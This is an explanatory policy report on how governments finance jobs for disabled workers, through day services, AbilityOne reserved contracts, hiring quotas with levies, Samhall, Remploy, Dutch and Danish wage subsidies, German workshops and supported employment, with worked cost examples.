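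NJCDD's *How many individuals participate in integrated employment services* (2026), a fact sheet from New Jersey's council on developmental disabilities, reproduces figures from the same Institute's national survey. In 2023 day and employment services cost $12.1 billion from all sources and served 646,601 people, an average of about $18,700 each. Only 139,000 of those people were in services leading to or supporting jobs alongside workers without disabilities, and about half a million were in other services. Employers reported only about 41,000 workers under certificates the following spring, so most publicly funded day care and training already takes place without a certificate job. This supports the claim that much of a workshop's care would continue if the work ended.

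The money has not shifted towards ordinary jobs as certificates have declined. *National Day and Employment Service Trends in MR/DD Agencies* (Winsor and Butterworth, 2007) reports that integrated employment received 12 percent of day and employment funding in 2004. In 2023 it received 9.1 percent. Changes in how states classify services may explain some of the difference. Payment rules also play a part. Officials told GAO in 2021 that some states paid providers less for helping someone in an ordinary job than for other services. One expert said a workshop could earn more from contracts that its clients filled than from helping them leave. In GAO's *Disability Employment*, published in September 2026, a provider said that hourly payment gives providers no financial reason to reduce their help as a worker gains skill.

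GAO found that when Colorado and Oregon ended subminimum wages, many of the former workers the states could track went into Medicaid programmes that did not include jobs. Public funding of their care continued, but some former workers had to join a waiting list to attend on more days, according to GAO's interviews. ANCOR's *Connections* (2026) reports that 552,339 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities across the country were waiting for state services in 2025, up 8 percent in a year. ANCOR represents service providers and so has an interest in more funding. It also warns that the 2025 federal budget law cuts nearly $1 trillion from Medicaid. Many of the law's Medicaid changes take effect only in the 2027 fiscal year or later, according to *A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead* by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

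Someone already enrolled in Medicaid services could therefore probably keep some care after losing a workshop job, though perhaps for fewer days a week. A person still on a waiting list might lose both the job and the care.

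## Reserved contracts and hiring quotas

Grants and donations cover a workshop's shortfall directly and appear in somebody's budget. Governments can also keep disabled people in work by requiring others to buy from them or hire them. Under a reserved contract, a federal office that needs mops must get them from an organisation that employs disabled people. Quotas require companies to give a set share of their jobs to disabled people and, under a quota with levy, to pay a charge for each place left unfilled. Both rules put the cost into prices or payrolls, where it is harder to see than a subsidy.

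### How AbilityOne works

The main American system of reserved contracts dates from the Wagner-O'Day Act of 1938, which required federal agencies to buy brooms and mops made by blind people. In 1971 Congress extended the programme to people with other severe disabilities and to services as well as goods. GAO's *Employing People with Blindness or Severe Disabilities* (2013) describes the programme, now called AbilityOne, as the largest single source of jobs for these workers. Services such as cleaning, landscaping and staffing call centres then made up 65 percent of its projects.

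Federal agencies must buy the products and services on the Procurement List from participating nonprofits. A commission of 15 members appointed by the president maintains the list. Two organisations, National Industries for the Blind and SourceAmerica, choose a nonprofit to develop each proposal and recommend it to the Commission. The Commission's rule on competition in the Federal Register (2024) sets out four tests for listing. The work must have the potential to employ enough disabled people, the nonprofit must meet the programme's conditions and be able to do the job, and the Commission must consider whether listing would harm the current contractor. GAO found that a listed project could stay with the same nonprofit indefinitely.

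To qualify, a nonprofit must have disabled people perform at least 75 percent of its direct labour hours, including hours worked for other customers. Direct labour means making the product or delivering the service. It excludes supervision and administration, so supervisors and administrators need not be disabled.

The Commission makes the final decision on the price the government pays, which the law calls the "fair market price". GAO reported that the Commission's guidance defines this as the price a buyer and seller would agree on if neither were under any compulsion, but the federal agency has to buy. The agency and the nonprofit negotiate the price, and the U.S. AbilityOne Commission (2007) prefers that they analyse prices rather than costs. Commission staff told GAO that the result is not necessarily the lowest possible price, because a less productive workforce can raise a nonprofit's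 costs. The price therefore includes an allowance for low productivity, but nobody has to state its size.

In 2012, Commission staff rejected 77 percent of first pricing proposals, mostly for poor documentation and sometimes because the price was too high. Some agencies and nonprofits later changed an approved price without telling the Commission, so it did not know what the government was paying.

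Many states give similar preferences in their purchasing. New York lets its preferred suppliers charge up to 15 percent above the prevailing market price.

### Jobs, pay and compliance

AbilityOne supported about 41,000 jobs and sold more than $4.7 billion of products and services in fiscal 2025, according to Government Executive's *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds* (2026). In fiscal 2012 it supported about 48,000 jobs on $2.8 billion of purchases. Sales per job rose from about $58,000 to $115,000, only partly because consumer prices rose by roughly 40 percent. Sales also pay for materials, equipment and staff without disabilities, so the amount a government reserves is a poor guide to how many disabled people get work. The two central organisations are funded by a percentage of the nonprofits' AbilityOne revenue,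 which rewards them for sales rather than jobs.

Kim, Levere and Magenheim (2025) found in *Do minimum wage increases induce changes in work behavior* that workers at a sample of these nonprofits earned an average of $10.94 an hour between 2015 and 2022 and worked about 25 hours a week. Their hourly pay was well above what workers typically earn under 14(c) certificates, partly because federal law sets a wage for each occupation and area on service contracts. In 2023, that wage was $16.12 an hour for a janitor in Philadelphia. Federal law sets no such wages for product contracts.

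Nonprofits could still pay subminimum wages on this work until the U.S. AbilityOne Commission's *Prohibition on the Payment of Subminimum Wages Under 14(c) Certificates* (2022) banned the practice. The rule took effect that October for new contracts and for existing ones when they were renewed or extended, and nonprofits could request up to a year to comply, according to Disability Scoop's *Federal Disability Employment Program Bans Subminimum Wage* (2022). The programme employed about 40,000 people in 2021 and did not shrink noticeably after the ban. This is little evidence of what happened to the workers who had been on subminimum wages, because they were already a small and declining group.

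The programme depends on inspections to ensure that its jobs go to the people it is for. After a whistleblower complained, the programme's inspector general found that 87 percent of nonprofits had broken at least one requirement in fiscal 2022, and that 50 had failed every review in the previous decade. Employees of one contractor, Arbor Products, complained in 2017 that it had fooled inspectors into believing that disabled people did all the direct labour. The Commission did not act until 2022, by which time Arbor had also fallen behind on its fees and lost its nonprofit status.

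The Commission said in a press release quoted by Government Executive that many of the problems arose during periods of disruption such as the pandemic, when it temporarily relaxed some rules. That cannot explain the nonprofits that had been failing since 2013. However, the 87 percent includes any breach, so it does not show how many nonprofits missed the 75 percent labour share. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, judged the repairs incomplete, noting in *AbilityOne downplayed years of nonprofit noncompliance that undercut its mission* (2026) that the Commission still relied on contractors to certify their own nonprofit status.

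### Who paid when the minimum wage rose?

Kim and colleagues studied whether higher minimum wages caused disabled people to lose their jobs. They used quarterly records from 177 AbilityOne nonprofits, covering a period with 259 state and local increases. For each increase, they measured the change from the year before to the year after and compared it with the change at nonprofits in places where the minimum wage had not changed. Many nonprofits already paid more than the new minimum, so the preferred estimate focuses on those where at least a fifth of workers were due a raise.

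Average pay at these nonprofits rose by 39 cents an hour. Employment rose by about 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and hours did not fall. The margin of error ranges from about 5 percent fewer jobs to about 7 percent more. For increases of $1 or more, the margin is about 8 percent either way, so the study rules out large losses more firmly than small ones.

For a nonprofit of average size, 39 cents an hour comes to about $54,000 a year, or 3.6 percent of wages. After the larger increases, workers bore some of this cost because fewer of them received fringe benefits (money on top of the wage for things like health insurance) and the value of those benefits fell. Nonprofits facing a large increase also became 13 percent more likely to have someone on a subminimum wage, which the 2022 ban now prevents on AbilityOne contracts. Federal agencies probably paid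 part of the cost too, because a higher wage can lead a nonprofit to renegotiate the price of its products. The study's main outcomes do not include contract prices, so the split between workers, taxpayers and the nonprofits' other funds is unknown.

The setting helps to explain why the jobs survived. A nonprofit that replaced disabled workers with more productive ones would risk falling below 75 percent and losing its contracts. Many of these organisations also exist to employ disabled people, unlike nonprofits in general, where other research has found that minimum wage increases reduce employment. The average increase was only 66 cents, the study followed each increase for a year, and the nonprofits that volunteered their records were larger and paid better than the rest. The study is good evidence that buyers under reserved contracts and employers committed to hiring disabled people can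 absorb a modest rise in labour costs, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a large and permanent one.

### A quota in figures

Germany requires employers with at least 20 jobs to fill 5 percent of them with severely disabled people. Those that fall short pay a monthly charge for each unfilled place, and the charge increases the further they are from the target. The money goes into funds that support disabled people's employment. At current rates, a company with 200 jobs, which must therefore fill ten places, would owe the following:

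| Severely disabled employees | Share of jobs | Monthly charge per unfilled place | Levy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | €815 | €97,800 |
| 1 | 0.5% | €405 | €43,740 |
| 5 | 2.5% | €275 | €16,500 |
| 6 | 3% | €155 | €7,440 |
| 9 | 4.5% | €155 | €1,860 |
| 10 | 5% | none | €0 |

Hiring its first disabled worker saves the company €54,060 a year in levy, more than the roughly €29,000 it costs to pay someone the German minimum wage full-time, before social contributions. Hiring the tenth saves €1,860. An employer that cared only about money would hire a disabled worker if the levy saved was larger than the amount by which the worker's cost exceeded the value of their work. The levy therefore gives the company a much stronger reason to hire its first disabled worker than its tenth.

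The best evidence on whether quotas create jobs comes from comparing firms just above and below the size at which a quota starts to apply, since these firms are otherwise much alike. Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 others and charges a levy on those that fall short. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013), in *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand for Disabled Workers?*, estimated that firms at the threshold employed about 12 percent more disabled workers because of the levy. Because most small firms employ few disabled people, this amounts to a few extra jobs per hundred firms.

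Enforcing a quota may matter more than having one. Szerman (2022) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Disability Hiring Quotas* that disabled people's employment and earnings in Brazil rose most in the areas where stricter enforcement affected more firms. Barnay, Duguet and colleagues (2019) found in *An evaluation of the 1987 French Disabled Workers Act* that disabled people's employment in private firms fell after France introduced its quota. They suspected that firms preferred paying the levy to hiring disabled workers. That would better explain why employment didn't rise than why it fell, so other changes in the French labour market may have played a part. Together, the studies suggest that a levy can produce modest gains.

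Employers can also meet a quota without giving anyone a new job. Quotas count people with an official disability status, so a firm can improve its figures by persuading existing employees to register. In Germany, a firm that buys from a sheltered workshop can deduct half the labour cost of those orders from its levy, so it can meet part of its hiring obligation through purchases.

Japan also has a quota with a levy. Some companies there rent plots on farms run by a contractor, which finds disabled workers to grow vegetables on them. The workers are on the company's payroll and count towards its quota, but they work apart from its other staff on something unrelated to its business. More than a thousand companies were doing this by 2023. In 2018 an inquiry found that the government's own ministries and agencies had wrongly counted about 3,700 people as disabled employees, including some who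 had retired or died.

### The American hiring goal

The United States has never had a general quota for disabled workers. From 2014 it had a weaker version for companies with federal contracts, which were supposed to aim for a workforce that was 7 percent disabled. Contractors paid no levy for missing the goal, but they had to invite applicants and employees to say whether they had a disability, and use the answers to track their progress.

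The Department of Labor abolished the goal in a rule of 21 August 2026 that took effect a month later. According to the law firm Seyfarth (2026), the Department was concerned that some contractors had treated the goal as a quota, and argued that asking applicants about disability was in tension with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which restricts such questions. The law firm Thompson Coburn explains in *OFCCP finalizes changes to federal contractor obligations for individuals with disabilities* that the goal could not continue without the questions, because a contractor that does not know who is disabled cannot tell whether it has reached 7 percent. Contractors must still avoid discrimination and make reasonable accommodations.

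The American Association of People with Disabilities condemned the change in *On Labor Day, AAPD Strongly Condemns Department of Labor Actions* (Davidson, 2026). It credits goals and self-identification with helping to raise the employment rate of working-age disabled people from 19.2 percent in 2009 to 22.5 percent in 2023. The figures only weakly support that claim, because they begin five years before the goal did and end after remote work spread, which may have helped disabled people find jobs. The association also objects that, without the data, nobody will be able to tell whether contractors are hiring fewer disabled people, and that objection is hard to answer.

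### When the alternative gets much cheaper

The hidden cost of a reserved contract is the difference between its price and what the buyer would have paid elsewhere. Suppose a nonprofit cleans a federal building for $100,000 a year, and an ordinary contractor would do it for $95,000. The hidden cost is $5,000. If cleaning machines cut the contractor's price to $30,000, the hidden cost rises to $70,000, even though the nonprofit's work and price haven't changed. Under New York's 15 percent limit, the nonprofit could charge only $34,500 and would have to find the other $65,500 elsewhere or dismiss workers. AbilityOne has no fixed limit, but the law requires the Commission to revise prices as market conditions change.

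Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2017, when the Army and a nonprofit could not agree on a price for maintaining Fort Polk, a base in Louisiana. The nonprofit wanted about $115 million over five years, and the Army expected to pay $75 million. After eight months the Army said it might give the work to the nearby city of Leesville instead, and the nonprofit settled for just under $76 million. A cheaper alternative set the price even though the Army was legally obliged to use the programme. The nonprofit's first figure may have been a bargaining position, however, and the account in the Federal Register does not cover the effect on jobs or wages.

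The military can exert this pressure because it accounts for more than half of AbilityOne's sales. The Commission responded with its 2024 rule, which lets nonprofits compete on price for large contracts, as long as price does not count for more than other factors. Many disabled employees wrote to object, fearing that their employers would cut jobs to win contracts. In a trial at Fort Knox, the winner expected to employ 45 people with significant disabilities, up from 30 under the previous contractor. But the Commission had let bidders on that project drop below the 75 percent share, so the trial does not show that competition would also increase jobs for disabled people under the normal rule.

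A government can instead hide the cheaper product from its buyers. The Commission's policy is to remove commercial items from federal purchasing websites if they are essentially the same as something on the Procurement List. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, alleged that this policy led to foreign goods replacing American ones. In September the Commission's chair, Brandt (2026), denied this and argued that the policy only protects the obligation to buy. It does protect the nonprofits' sales, but taxpayers still pay the difference in price, and a larger difference gives other agencies more reason to challenge the policy.

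Guaranteed sales also would not ensure jobs if the nonprofits bought the machines themselves. The 75 percent rule governs disabled workers' share of the hours people work, not the total number of hours. A nonprofit with 100 production workers, 75 of them disabled, could automate most of the work, keep six disabled workers and two others, and still comply.

Quotas have the same weakness, because they reserve a share of whatever jobs exist. If the German company cut its staff from 200 to 100, its obligation would fall from ten disabled workers to five, and with fewer than 20 jobs it would have no obligation. A firm pays the levy for employing too few disabled people, but not for replacing workers with machines.

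Cheap machines would also make paying the levy more attractive. Suppose a disabled employee costs €29,000 a year and does work worth €28,000. The €1,000 shortfall is less than the levy the company saves with each hire, even the tenth, so it does best by filling all ten places. If a machine can do the same work for €5,000, the employee's work is worth only €5,000 to the company, and the shortfall rises to €24,000. The company would save money by keeping one disabled employee and paying the levy on the other nine places. To make all ten employees worth keeping, the government would have to charge more than €2,000 a month for each unfilled place, about 13 times the lowest current rate.

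## State-run workplaces and wage subsidies

A government can also ensure that disabled workers earn an ordinary wage by paying the difference between that wage and the value of their work. Their pay then no longer depends on their output, and the cost appears in a public budget instead of in prices or a levy. Sweden does this through a state-owned company, and Britain did it for more than sixty years through a chain of factories. Denmark and the Netherlands turned to wage subsidies, in which public money covers part of the wages employers pay to workers whom officials judge less productive.

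### What a subsidy rewards

A subsidy affects hiring in the same way as the levy an employer saves under a quota. It makes a worker worth hiring if:

net output + subsidy ≥ wage

A flat-rate subsidy is the same percentage of the wage for every eligible worker. A subsidy tied to assessed productivity is larger for people with lower ratings. A state-owned employer may instead get a block grant, a single yearly sum for the whole organisation.

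Suppose three people each earn €100 a day, and their net output is worth €80, €50 and €20. The table shows how much the employer gains or loses by employing each of them.

| Worker's net output | Flat subsidy of 50% | Subsidy tied to productivity | Block grant of a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | +€30 | €0 | −€20 |
| €50 | €0 | €0 | −€50 |
| €20 | −€30 | €0 | −€80 |

Suppose an employer needs subsidies of €20, €50 and €80 to break even on three workers. A flat subsidy of €50 overpays the employer for the most productive worker and gives it no reason to hire the least productive. A subsidy tied to each worker's productivity covers the shortfall for all three. But it depends on accurate productivity ratings, and employers gain from low ones, as they do under 14(c) certificates. Underrating a worker lowers their wages under a certificate, whereas under the tied subsidy it makes the taxpayer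 pay too much.

A block grant doesn't grow when the employer takes on another person, so every worker costs the employer money, and the least productive cost the most. A company funded this way does best financially by employing the most productive people, and as few of them as its instructions allow.

Sweden bases its wage subsidy for ordinary employers on how much a disability reduces a person's capacity in a particular job. *Ökad kvalitet hos Samhall och fler vägar till skyddat arbete* (Samhallutredningen, 2025), a government inquiry's report, proposed reimbursing nonprofits that offer sheltered work at a flat rate of 75 percent of sheltered workers' wage costs, plus a third of the cost of the staff time spent supporting them. The payment for support matters because a productivity rating does not account for the supervision a worker needs.

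### Samhall

Samhall, Sweden's state-owned employer of disabled people, runs on a block grant. It employs people whose capacity for work is so reduced that they cannot get another job, and the Public Employment Service decides whom to refer. Its workers clean, do laundry, assemble products and maintain buildings for about 3,700 customers, and their wages follow collective agreements with trade unions. According to Samhall's *Annual Report 2025*, 20,620 people held sheltered jobs at the end of that year. Another 1,759 were in development jobs, which last one or two years and give priority to people under 30.

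The state paid Samhall SEK 7,585 million in 2025, or about SEK 339,000 per worker, and customers paid SEK 3,435 million. That came to SEK 213 from the state and SEK 96 in sales for each hour of wages. Sales covered about 30 percent of Samhall's costs, slightly less than the 36 percent at the New York workshop whose accounts GAO examined. But the New York workers earned $1.37 an hour, while Samhall's workers earn a negotiated wage.

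The grant compensates Samhall for slow work and for having to operate all over Sweden, offer many kinds of task, adapt jobs to individuals and avoid redundancies as far as possible. Samhall must match its competitors' prices rather than use the grant to undercut them.

The state also wants at least 1,500 people a year to leave Samhall for ordinary jobs. In 2025, 1,310 did, about 6 percent of the workforce. Anyone who leaves can come back within a year, and the share who did rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 68 percent in 2025.

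The people who leave Samhall are often not its longest-serving workers. Samhallutredningen found that workers in development jobs made 36 percent of the moves out of Samhall in 2023 but were only 8 percent of the workforce. They were younger and their contracts were about to end, so some would probably have found work without Samhall's help. One in three people in sheltered jobs had been at the company for more than ten years.

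Part of the explanation is the incentive to keep good workers. The inquiry concluded that Samhall's finances push it to recruit and retain highly productive people where it can. A manager who helps a team's best cleaner leave still has to get the same building cleaned the next day. Customers rarely hire the workers either, because most bought a cleaning service to avoid employing cleaners. The hamburger chain Max is an exception, hiring about 25 people a year.

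Workers have their own reasons to stay, since the inquiry noted that other employers struggle to match Samhall's pay and job security. But Laila Karlsson, a cleaner whom Samhall features in its annual report, says she earns significantly more since moving to the property services company ISS. Some people could not hold an ordinary job. When Sweden's national audit office surveyed Samhall's front-line managers, 61 percent said that fewer than half of their sheltered workers could make a lasting move to one.

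Samhall cites an analysis by the consultancy Payoff, which found that a move to an ordinary job often yields more than 20 times the initial investment. That can be true only of people who stay in the new job and would not have found it on their own. Because so many people return to Samhall, the figure is a poor guide to the value of the average place there.

The inquiry proposed a target that rewards lasting moves. It also proposed hiring fewer new workers, which would cut sheltered jobs by 5 percent and pay for better support. New workers would spend a quarter of their first two years in training that does not count towards their wages, so they would earn a quarter less during that time. In March 2026 the government was still considering the proposals.

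### Remploy

Remploy was a state-owned British manufacturer that the government subsidised from 1946 to employ disabled people, at first mainly injured soldiers and miners. In 2011–12 it employed 2,150 disabled people in 54 factories, making things like car parts and school furniture. According to the National Audit Office's *The disposal of Remploy businesses* (2014), the factories lost £49 million that year and received £53 million in subsidies, or about £24,700 per disabled worker.

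In June 2011 an independent review by Liz Sayce recommended that the government stop running the factories. Ministers accepted its arguments that money should follow disabled people rather than institutions, and that segregated jobs were inconsistent with equality. In their statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 7th March 2012* (2012), they also said that Remploy used about a fifth of the specialist disability employment budget to support roughly 2,200 people.

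The minister, Maria Miller, contrasted the £25,000 a year for a Remploy place with £3,000 for a grant from Access to Work, a programme that helps disabled people in ordinary jobs. Full Fact's *Does every Remploy place cost £25,000?* (2012) explains that both figures divide a scheme's total cost by the number of people in it. The Remploy money paid for a job, including the factory and its supervisors, while an Access to Work grant supports someone whose wages another employer already pays. Carley's *Remploy workers strike over plant closures* (2012) reports that trade unions raised this objection at the time, arguing that other public schemes did not themselves provide jobs. The £25,000 also overstates what the government would save, because people who lose their jobs may claim benefits and stop paying income tax.

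The government closed the last factories in 2013. It set aside £8 million to help disabled staff for up to 18 months, including personal budgets averaging about £2,500, according to Disability Rights UK's *Getting in, staying in and getting on*. A minister reported that 1,103 former workers had accepted help by the end of June 2013, of whom 400 were in work and 328 in training, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th July 2013* (2013).

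By October 2014 the government was reporting that 1,507 people had accepted help and 774 were in work. One MP, quoted in Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament, treated these as separate groups and concluded that twice as many were out of work as in it. The 774 were almost certainly among the 1,507, so 51 percent had a job and 733 did not. CPBML's *Hundreds of Remploy workers still jobless* (2015), an article in a small communist party's newspaper, also gives the number out of work as 733.

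The GMB trade union gave a much lower figure, saying that only 25 percent of the more than 2,000 people laid off had found new work, often with shorter hours and lower pay, according to the Chartered Management Institute's *Three quarters of ex-Remploy staff are unemployed*. The union counted everyone who lost a job, while the government left out people who retired or refused help. Together the figures suggest that between a quarter and a half found work. The factories closed during a weak recovery from recession, so some of these people might have done better a few years later.

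### The Dutch reform of 2015

The Netherlands ended its sheltered employment scheme more gradually. From 1 January 2015 the scheme admitted nobody new, but people already in it could stay. Municipalities became responsible for later applicants and could pay ordinary employers a subsidy to hire them.

Existing workers were mostly unharmed. SEO Economisch Onderzoek's *Perspectief WSW onder de Participatiewet* (2018) found that 91 percent of those with permanent contracts and 85 percent of those with temporary ones were still in work two years later. People still on the waiting list lost out. The Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP) followed them first in *How have people on the waiting list for sheltered employment fared?* (2018) and then in its final evaluation of the law.

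*Vijf jaar Participatiewet* (Van Echtelt, 2020) reports that at least 55 percent of the people on the waiting list at the end of each year from 2010 to 2013 found work within four years. Of those waiting at the end of 2014, just before the scheme closed, only 39 percent did. This last group had about 11,000 people, so around 1,800 more would have found work at the earlier rate. The Dutch economy was recovering while they looked for work, which should have helped them.

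Before the reform, most people in this position went into sheltered employment, according to CPB and SCP's *De brede baten van werk* (2020). Closing the scheme removed the jobs they were waiting for, and ordinary employers replaced only some of those jobs.

Employers did use the subsidies, and the number of people with one rose from 1,230 at the end of 2015 to 13,870 in June 2018, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications. Young disabled people's chance of having a job rose from 29 percent under the previous law to 38 percent, according to the government's response to the final evaluation, also in Officiële bekendmakingen. The subsidies may therefore have helped people whom employers were nearly willing to hire, but done less for those who needed a workplace designed around them.

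The reform was a flawed test of subsidies against workshops. The government cut €1.7 billion from the budget when it gave municipalities the job, and many of them had trouble getting started, as Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, reported. Better-funded subsidies might have worked better, but a government that closes a workshop to save money is unlikely to fully fund the replacement.

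### Flex jobs and deadweight

When a subsidy goes to an employer that would have hired the worker anyway, economists call the cost deadweight. It makes each additional job more expensive than it looks:

cost per additional job = subsidy per worker ÷ (1 − deadweight share)

If a subsidy costs €10,000 a year and 40 percent of the workers would have been hired without it, each additional job costs €10,000 ÷ 0.6, or about €16,700. A complete calculation would also count other workers who lose out when an employer chooses the subsidised candidate.

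Measuring deadweight requires estimating what employers would have done without the subsidy. Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark's flex jobs, which began in 1998 for people with a lasting partial loss of work capacity. The state reimbursed employers for part of these workers' salaries.

In *Evaluating Employment Effects of Wage Subsidies for the Disabled*, an early draft, Datta Gupta and Larsen (2007) compared changes in employment among people with and without disabilities after flex jobs began. They found a clear gain mainly among disabled people aged 35 to 44, whose employment rate rose by 10.5 to 12.5 percentage points more than that of people without disabilities. They called the overall effect modest.

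*Evaluating Labour Market Effects of Wage Subsidies for the Disabled* (Datta Gupta and Larsen, 2010), a later version of the study, also examined disability benefits and found no effect on how many people received them. That is a warning sign, because a programme that moved many people from benefits into work should have reduced the number of claimants. Both results are uncertain, because the study compared two separate surveys, from 1994 and 2001, in which people reported their own disabilities, and the researchers could not define eligibility in quite the same way for both years.

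A later cut in the reimbursement provided a better test of whether employers hired fewer people when the state paid less. Datta Gupta, Larsen and Thomsen (2015) studied it in *Do wage subsidies for disabled workers reduce their non-employment?*, using difference-in-differences, the same method as Kim and colleagues' minimum wage study. Hiring of disabled people who had been out of work fell.

Some employers stopped hiring when the subsidy shrank, so at least some of the money had paid for hires that would not have happened otherwise. The finding doesn't show how many other employers would have hired the same people without a subsidy. A government could spend less on those employers by limiting the subsidy to people who have been out of work for a long time, but it would then have to turn away workers who are about to lose a job because of a new disability.

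### Germany's allowance on top of benefits

German workshops also rely on public money, but most of it reaches the worker as a benefit instead of a wage. More than 300,000 disabled people work at about 3,000 workshop sites. They earn an average of €229 a month, according to Paritätischer Baden-Württemberg's *Entlohnung von Beschäftigten in Werkstätten für Menschen mit Behinderung* (2026), a briefing by a welfare federation. A full-time job at the German minimum wage pays more than ten times that before tax.

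The briefing gives the example of a man who earns €202 a month, made up of a basic amount of €126, a €24 performance-based supplement and a €52 work allowance. Basic income support brings his disposable income to €973, of which benefits supply €771, or 79 percent. After 20 years he can receive a disability pension instead, and would then have €1,051.

His output therefore has little effect on his total income, much as at Samhall. But he still claims benefits, and his payslip shows €202 for the month's work. Werkstatträte Deutschland, which represents elected workers' councils in the workshops, wants people to earn enough to live on without basic income support. It registered this demand with the German parliament as *Verbesserung der Einkommenssituation von Beschäftigten in Werkstätten (WfbM)* (2024) and updated the entry in June 2026. Paritätischer Baden-Württemberg takes the same position.

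The argument reached a much larger audience on 8 May 2026, when the satirical television programme *ZDF Magazin Royale* accused the workshops of exploitation. BAG WfbM, the workshops' national association, acknowledged the wide public attention in its *Stellungnahme zur Sendung „ZDF Magazin Royale“ vom 8. Mai 2026* (2026). In July the governing parties agreed on new rates of student aid. Basic pay in the workshops follows a training allowance that is linked to student aid, so a decision about student aid can raise a workshop's wage bill without increasing its income. The association responded with *Ausbildungsgeld und Grundbetrag entkoppeln, Entgeltsystem reformieren!* (2026), which calls for separating basic pay from the training allowance and reforming the whole pay system.

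Paying all 300,000 workers the minimum wage would add nearly €8 billion a year to wages if they worked full-time. If each of them then stopped claiming €771 a month in benefits, the government would save about €2.8 billion, leaving more than €5 billion to fund. The actual gap would be smaller, because many people work shorter hours and would pay some tax. Much of the pay debate is about who should provide that money.

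### When the grant stops growing

An open subsidy is a line in a budget, so a government can reduce its real value by leaving the amount unchanged. Samhall's grant stays the same in kronor unless politicians raise it, while its wages rise every year under collective agreements. If costs rose by 3 percent, Samhall would need about SEK 340 million more. To earn that from customers, it would have to increase sales by about 10 percent without spending anything extra.

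Samhall's operating profit of SEK 182 million in 2024 became a loss of SEK 274 million in 2025, according to its *Bokslutskommuniké 2025* (2026), although sales rose by SEK 119 million and the grant fell by only SEK 11 million. Samhallutredningen blamed the company's funding model for a long decline in quality. Samhall has too few managers to support its staff and too narrow a range of tasks, and much of its work suits only people who can be productive immediately. It therefore struggles to take the people with the greatest needs, although the inquiry estimated that at least 10,000 more people could qualify for sheltered work.

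Green (2026) reports in *Samhall går mot jätteförlust* that Samhall lost SEK 333 million in the first nine months of 2026 and was heading for its worst result in 20 years. Its managers asked the government for a crisis meeting, which took place on 20 October, and its chief executive said she hoped to avoid discussing redundancies among disabled staff. In November the caretaker government included an extra SEK 277 million for Samhall in its 2027 budget, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Myndigheter och muséer förlorare i övergångsbudgeten* (2026). Parliament is due to vote on the budget's spending limits on 9 December. The chief executive welcomed the money but said the company still needed a lasting solution.

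Extra money for subsidies does not automatically produce jobs, either, because a subsidy works only if someone finds an employer willing to use it. In 2025 Sweden budgeted SEK 13.2 billion for wage subsidies and related support at other employers but spent only SEK 11.7 billion, according to *Ekonomiskt utfall december 2025*, by the Public Employment Service (Arbetsförmedlingen). The unspent SEK 1.5 billion was more than five times Samhall's loss that year. Jobseekers no longer have a personal caseworker, and the inquiry thought it unreasonable to expect people far from the labour market to manage their own cases.

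German workshops may face pressure too. In September 2026 their association, BAG WfbM, responded to a federal and state working group's resolution on making benefit laws more efficient (*Stellungnahme zum Beschluss „Effizienter Ressourceneinsatz bei Leistungsgesetzen“*, 2026).

Cheaper machines would increase what the state has to pay toward any wage it tops up. If they halved the price of everything Samhall sells, the company would lose about SEK 1.7 billion a year in revenue, because it has to charge market prices. The state would then have to raise its grant by 23 percent to keep the same people at the same pay. Even if sales fell to zero, the grant would have to rise by only about 45 percent, because taxpayers already cover most of the cost of these jobs.

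If a machine halved the value of an unsubsidised worker's output, the state would have to cover about half of that worker's wage, having previously paid none of it. Samhall's workers make up less than 1 percent of employment in every Swedish county, so a similar guarantee for half the workforce would have to cover more than fifty times as many people.

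## Supported employment in ordinary jobs

A wage subsidy compensates an employer for a worker's low output. Under supported employment, the employer pays the whole wage, and public money pays for a job coach who teaches the work on site.

Supported employment reversed the usual order of training and placement. Workshops trained people first and placed them in jobs once staff judged them ready, which for most people never happened. In the late 1970s and 1980s, American agencies and university researchers began placing people first and training them afterwards. Many people with intellectual disabilities find it hard to apply a skill in a new place, so practice at a workshop bench may not help much in a hotel laundry. The agencies and researchers also dropped entry requirements because they thought nobody could predict who would manage an ordinary job.

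In *Does being in sheltered workshops improve the employment outcomes of supported employees with intellectual disabilities?* (2011), Robert Cimera, an American researcher on disability and employment, matched 4,904 people who had attended workshops before entering supported employment with 4,904 who had not. About 60 percent of each group had jobs, but the former workshop clients earned less, about $119 a week against $137, and their support cost more. Cimera matched people on characteristics such as diagnosis and gender, which leave out much of what makes one person harder to place in a job than another. The workshops may therefore have done no harm, but Cimera found no evidence that they prepared people for ordinary work.

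### From first meeting to fading support

The process starts with finding out what the person can do, often by watching them at home and around town instead of using a standard test. Suppose an agency is helping a woman who freezes on the telephone but sorts and copies documents accurately for hours. Few advertised jobs consist only of sorting and copying, so her employment specialist may struggle to find one that suits her.

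The specialist might instead carve a job out of existing ones. At an accounting firm, assistants who cost $24 an hour together spend ten hours a week scanning clients' papers. The specialist proposes that the firm hire the woman to do the scanning at $15 an hour, the local rate for simple office work. The specialist and the firm negotiate her hours, where she will sit, who will supervise her and what the coach will do.

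The job coach learns the job first, breaks it into small steps and teaches them to the worker one at a time, giving fewer prompts as the worker masters each step. The coach may also change the workplace, for example by colour-coding trays. At first the coach may stay for the whole shift, then for an hour a day, then for an occasional visit. Some agencies train or pay a colleague to take over part of the role, so that the worker can get help from someone who is always there.

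Support continues after the coach leaves, because a new manager or a new scanner can undo months of progress. In the United States, a state vocational rehabilitation agency usually pays for the first phase, which lasts up to 24 months, and Medicaid or another programme has to pay after that. If nobody does, the person may lose the job at the first serious problem.

Fading also makes the model affordable. If the woman works 12.5 hours a week and a $30-an-hour coach stays throughout, the coaching costs $375 a week, twice her wages. Once the coach visits for an hour a month, the coaching costs $30 a month.

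### How the job changes the rating

Suppose the woman scans at 80 percent of the assistants' speed and does the rest of their work, mostly telephone calls and scheduling, at 20 percent. A full-time assistant spends a quarter of the week scanning. The rules for commensurate wages require averaging by time, so her productivity rating as an assistant would be 35 percent. In the carved job, with the same abilities and tools, it is 80 percent.

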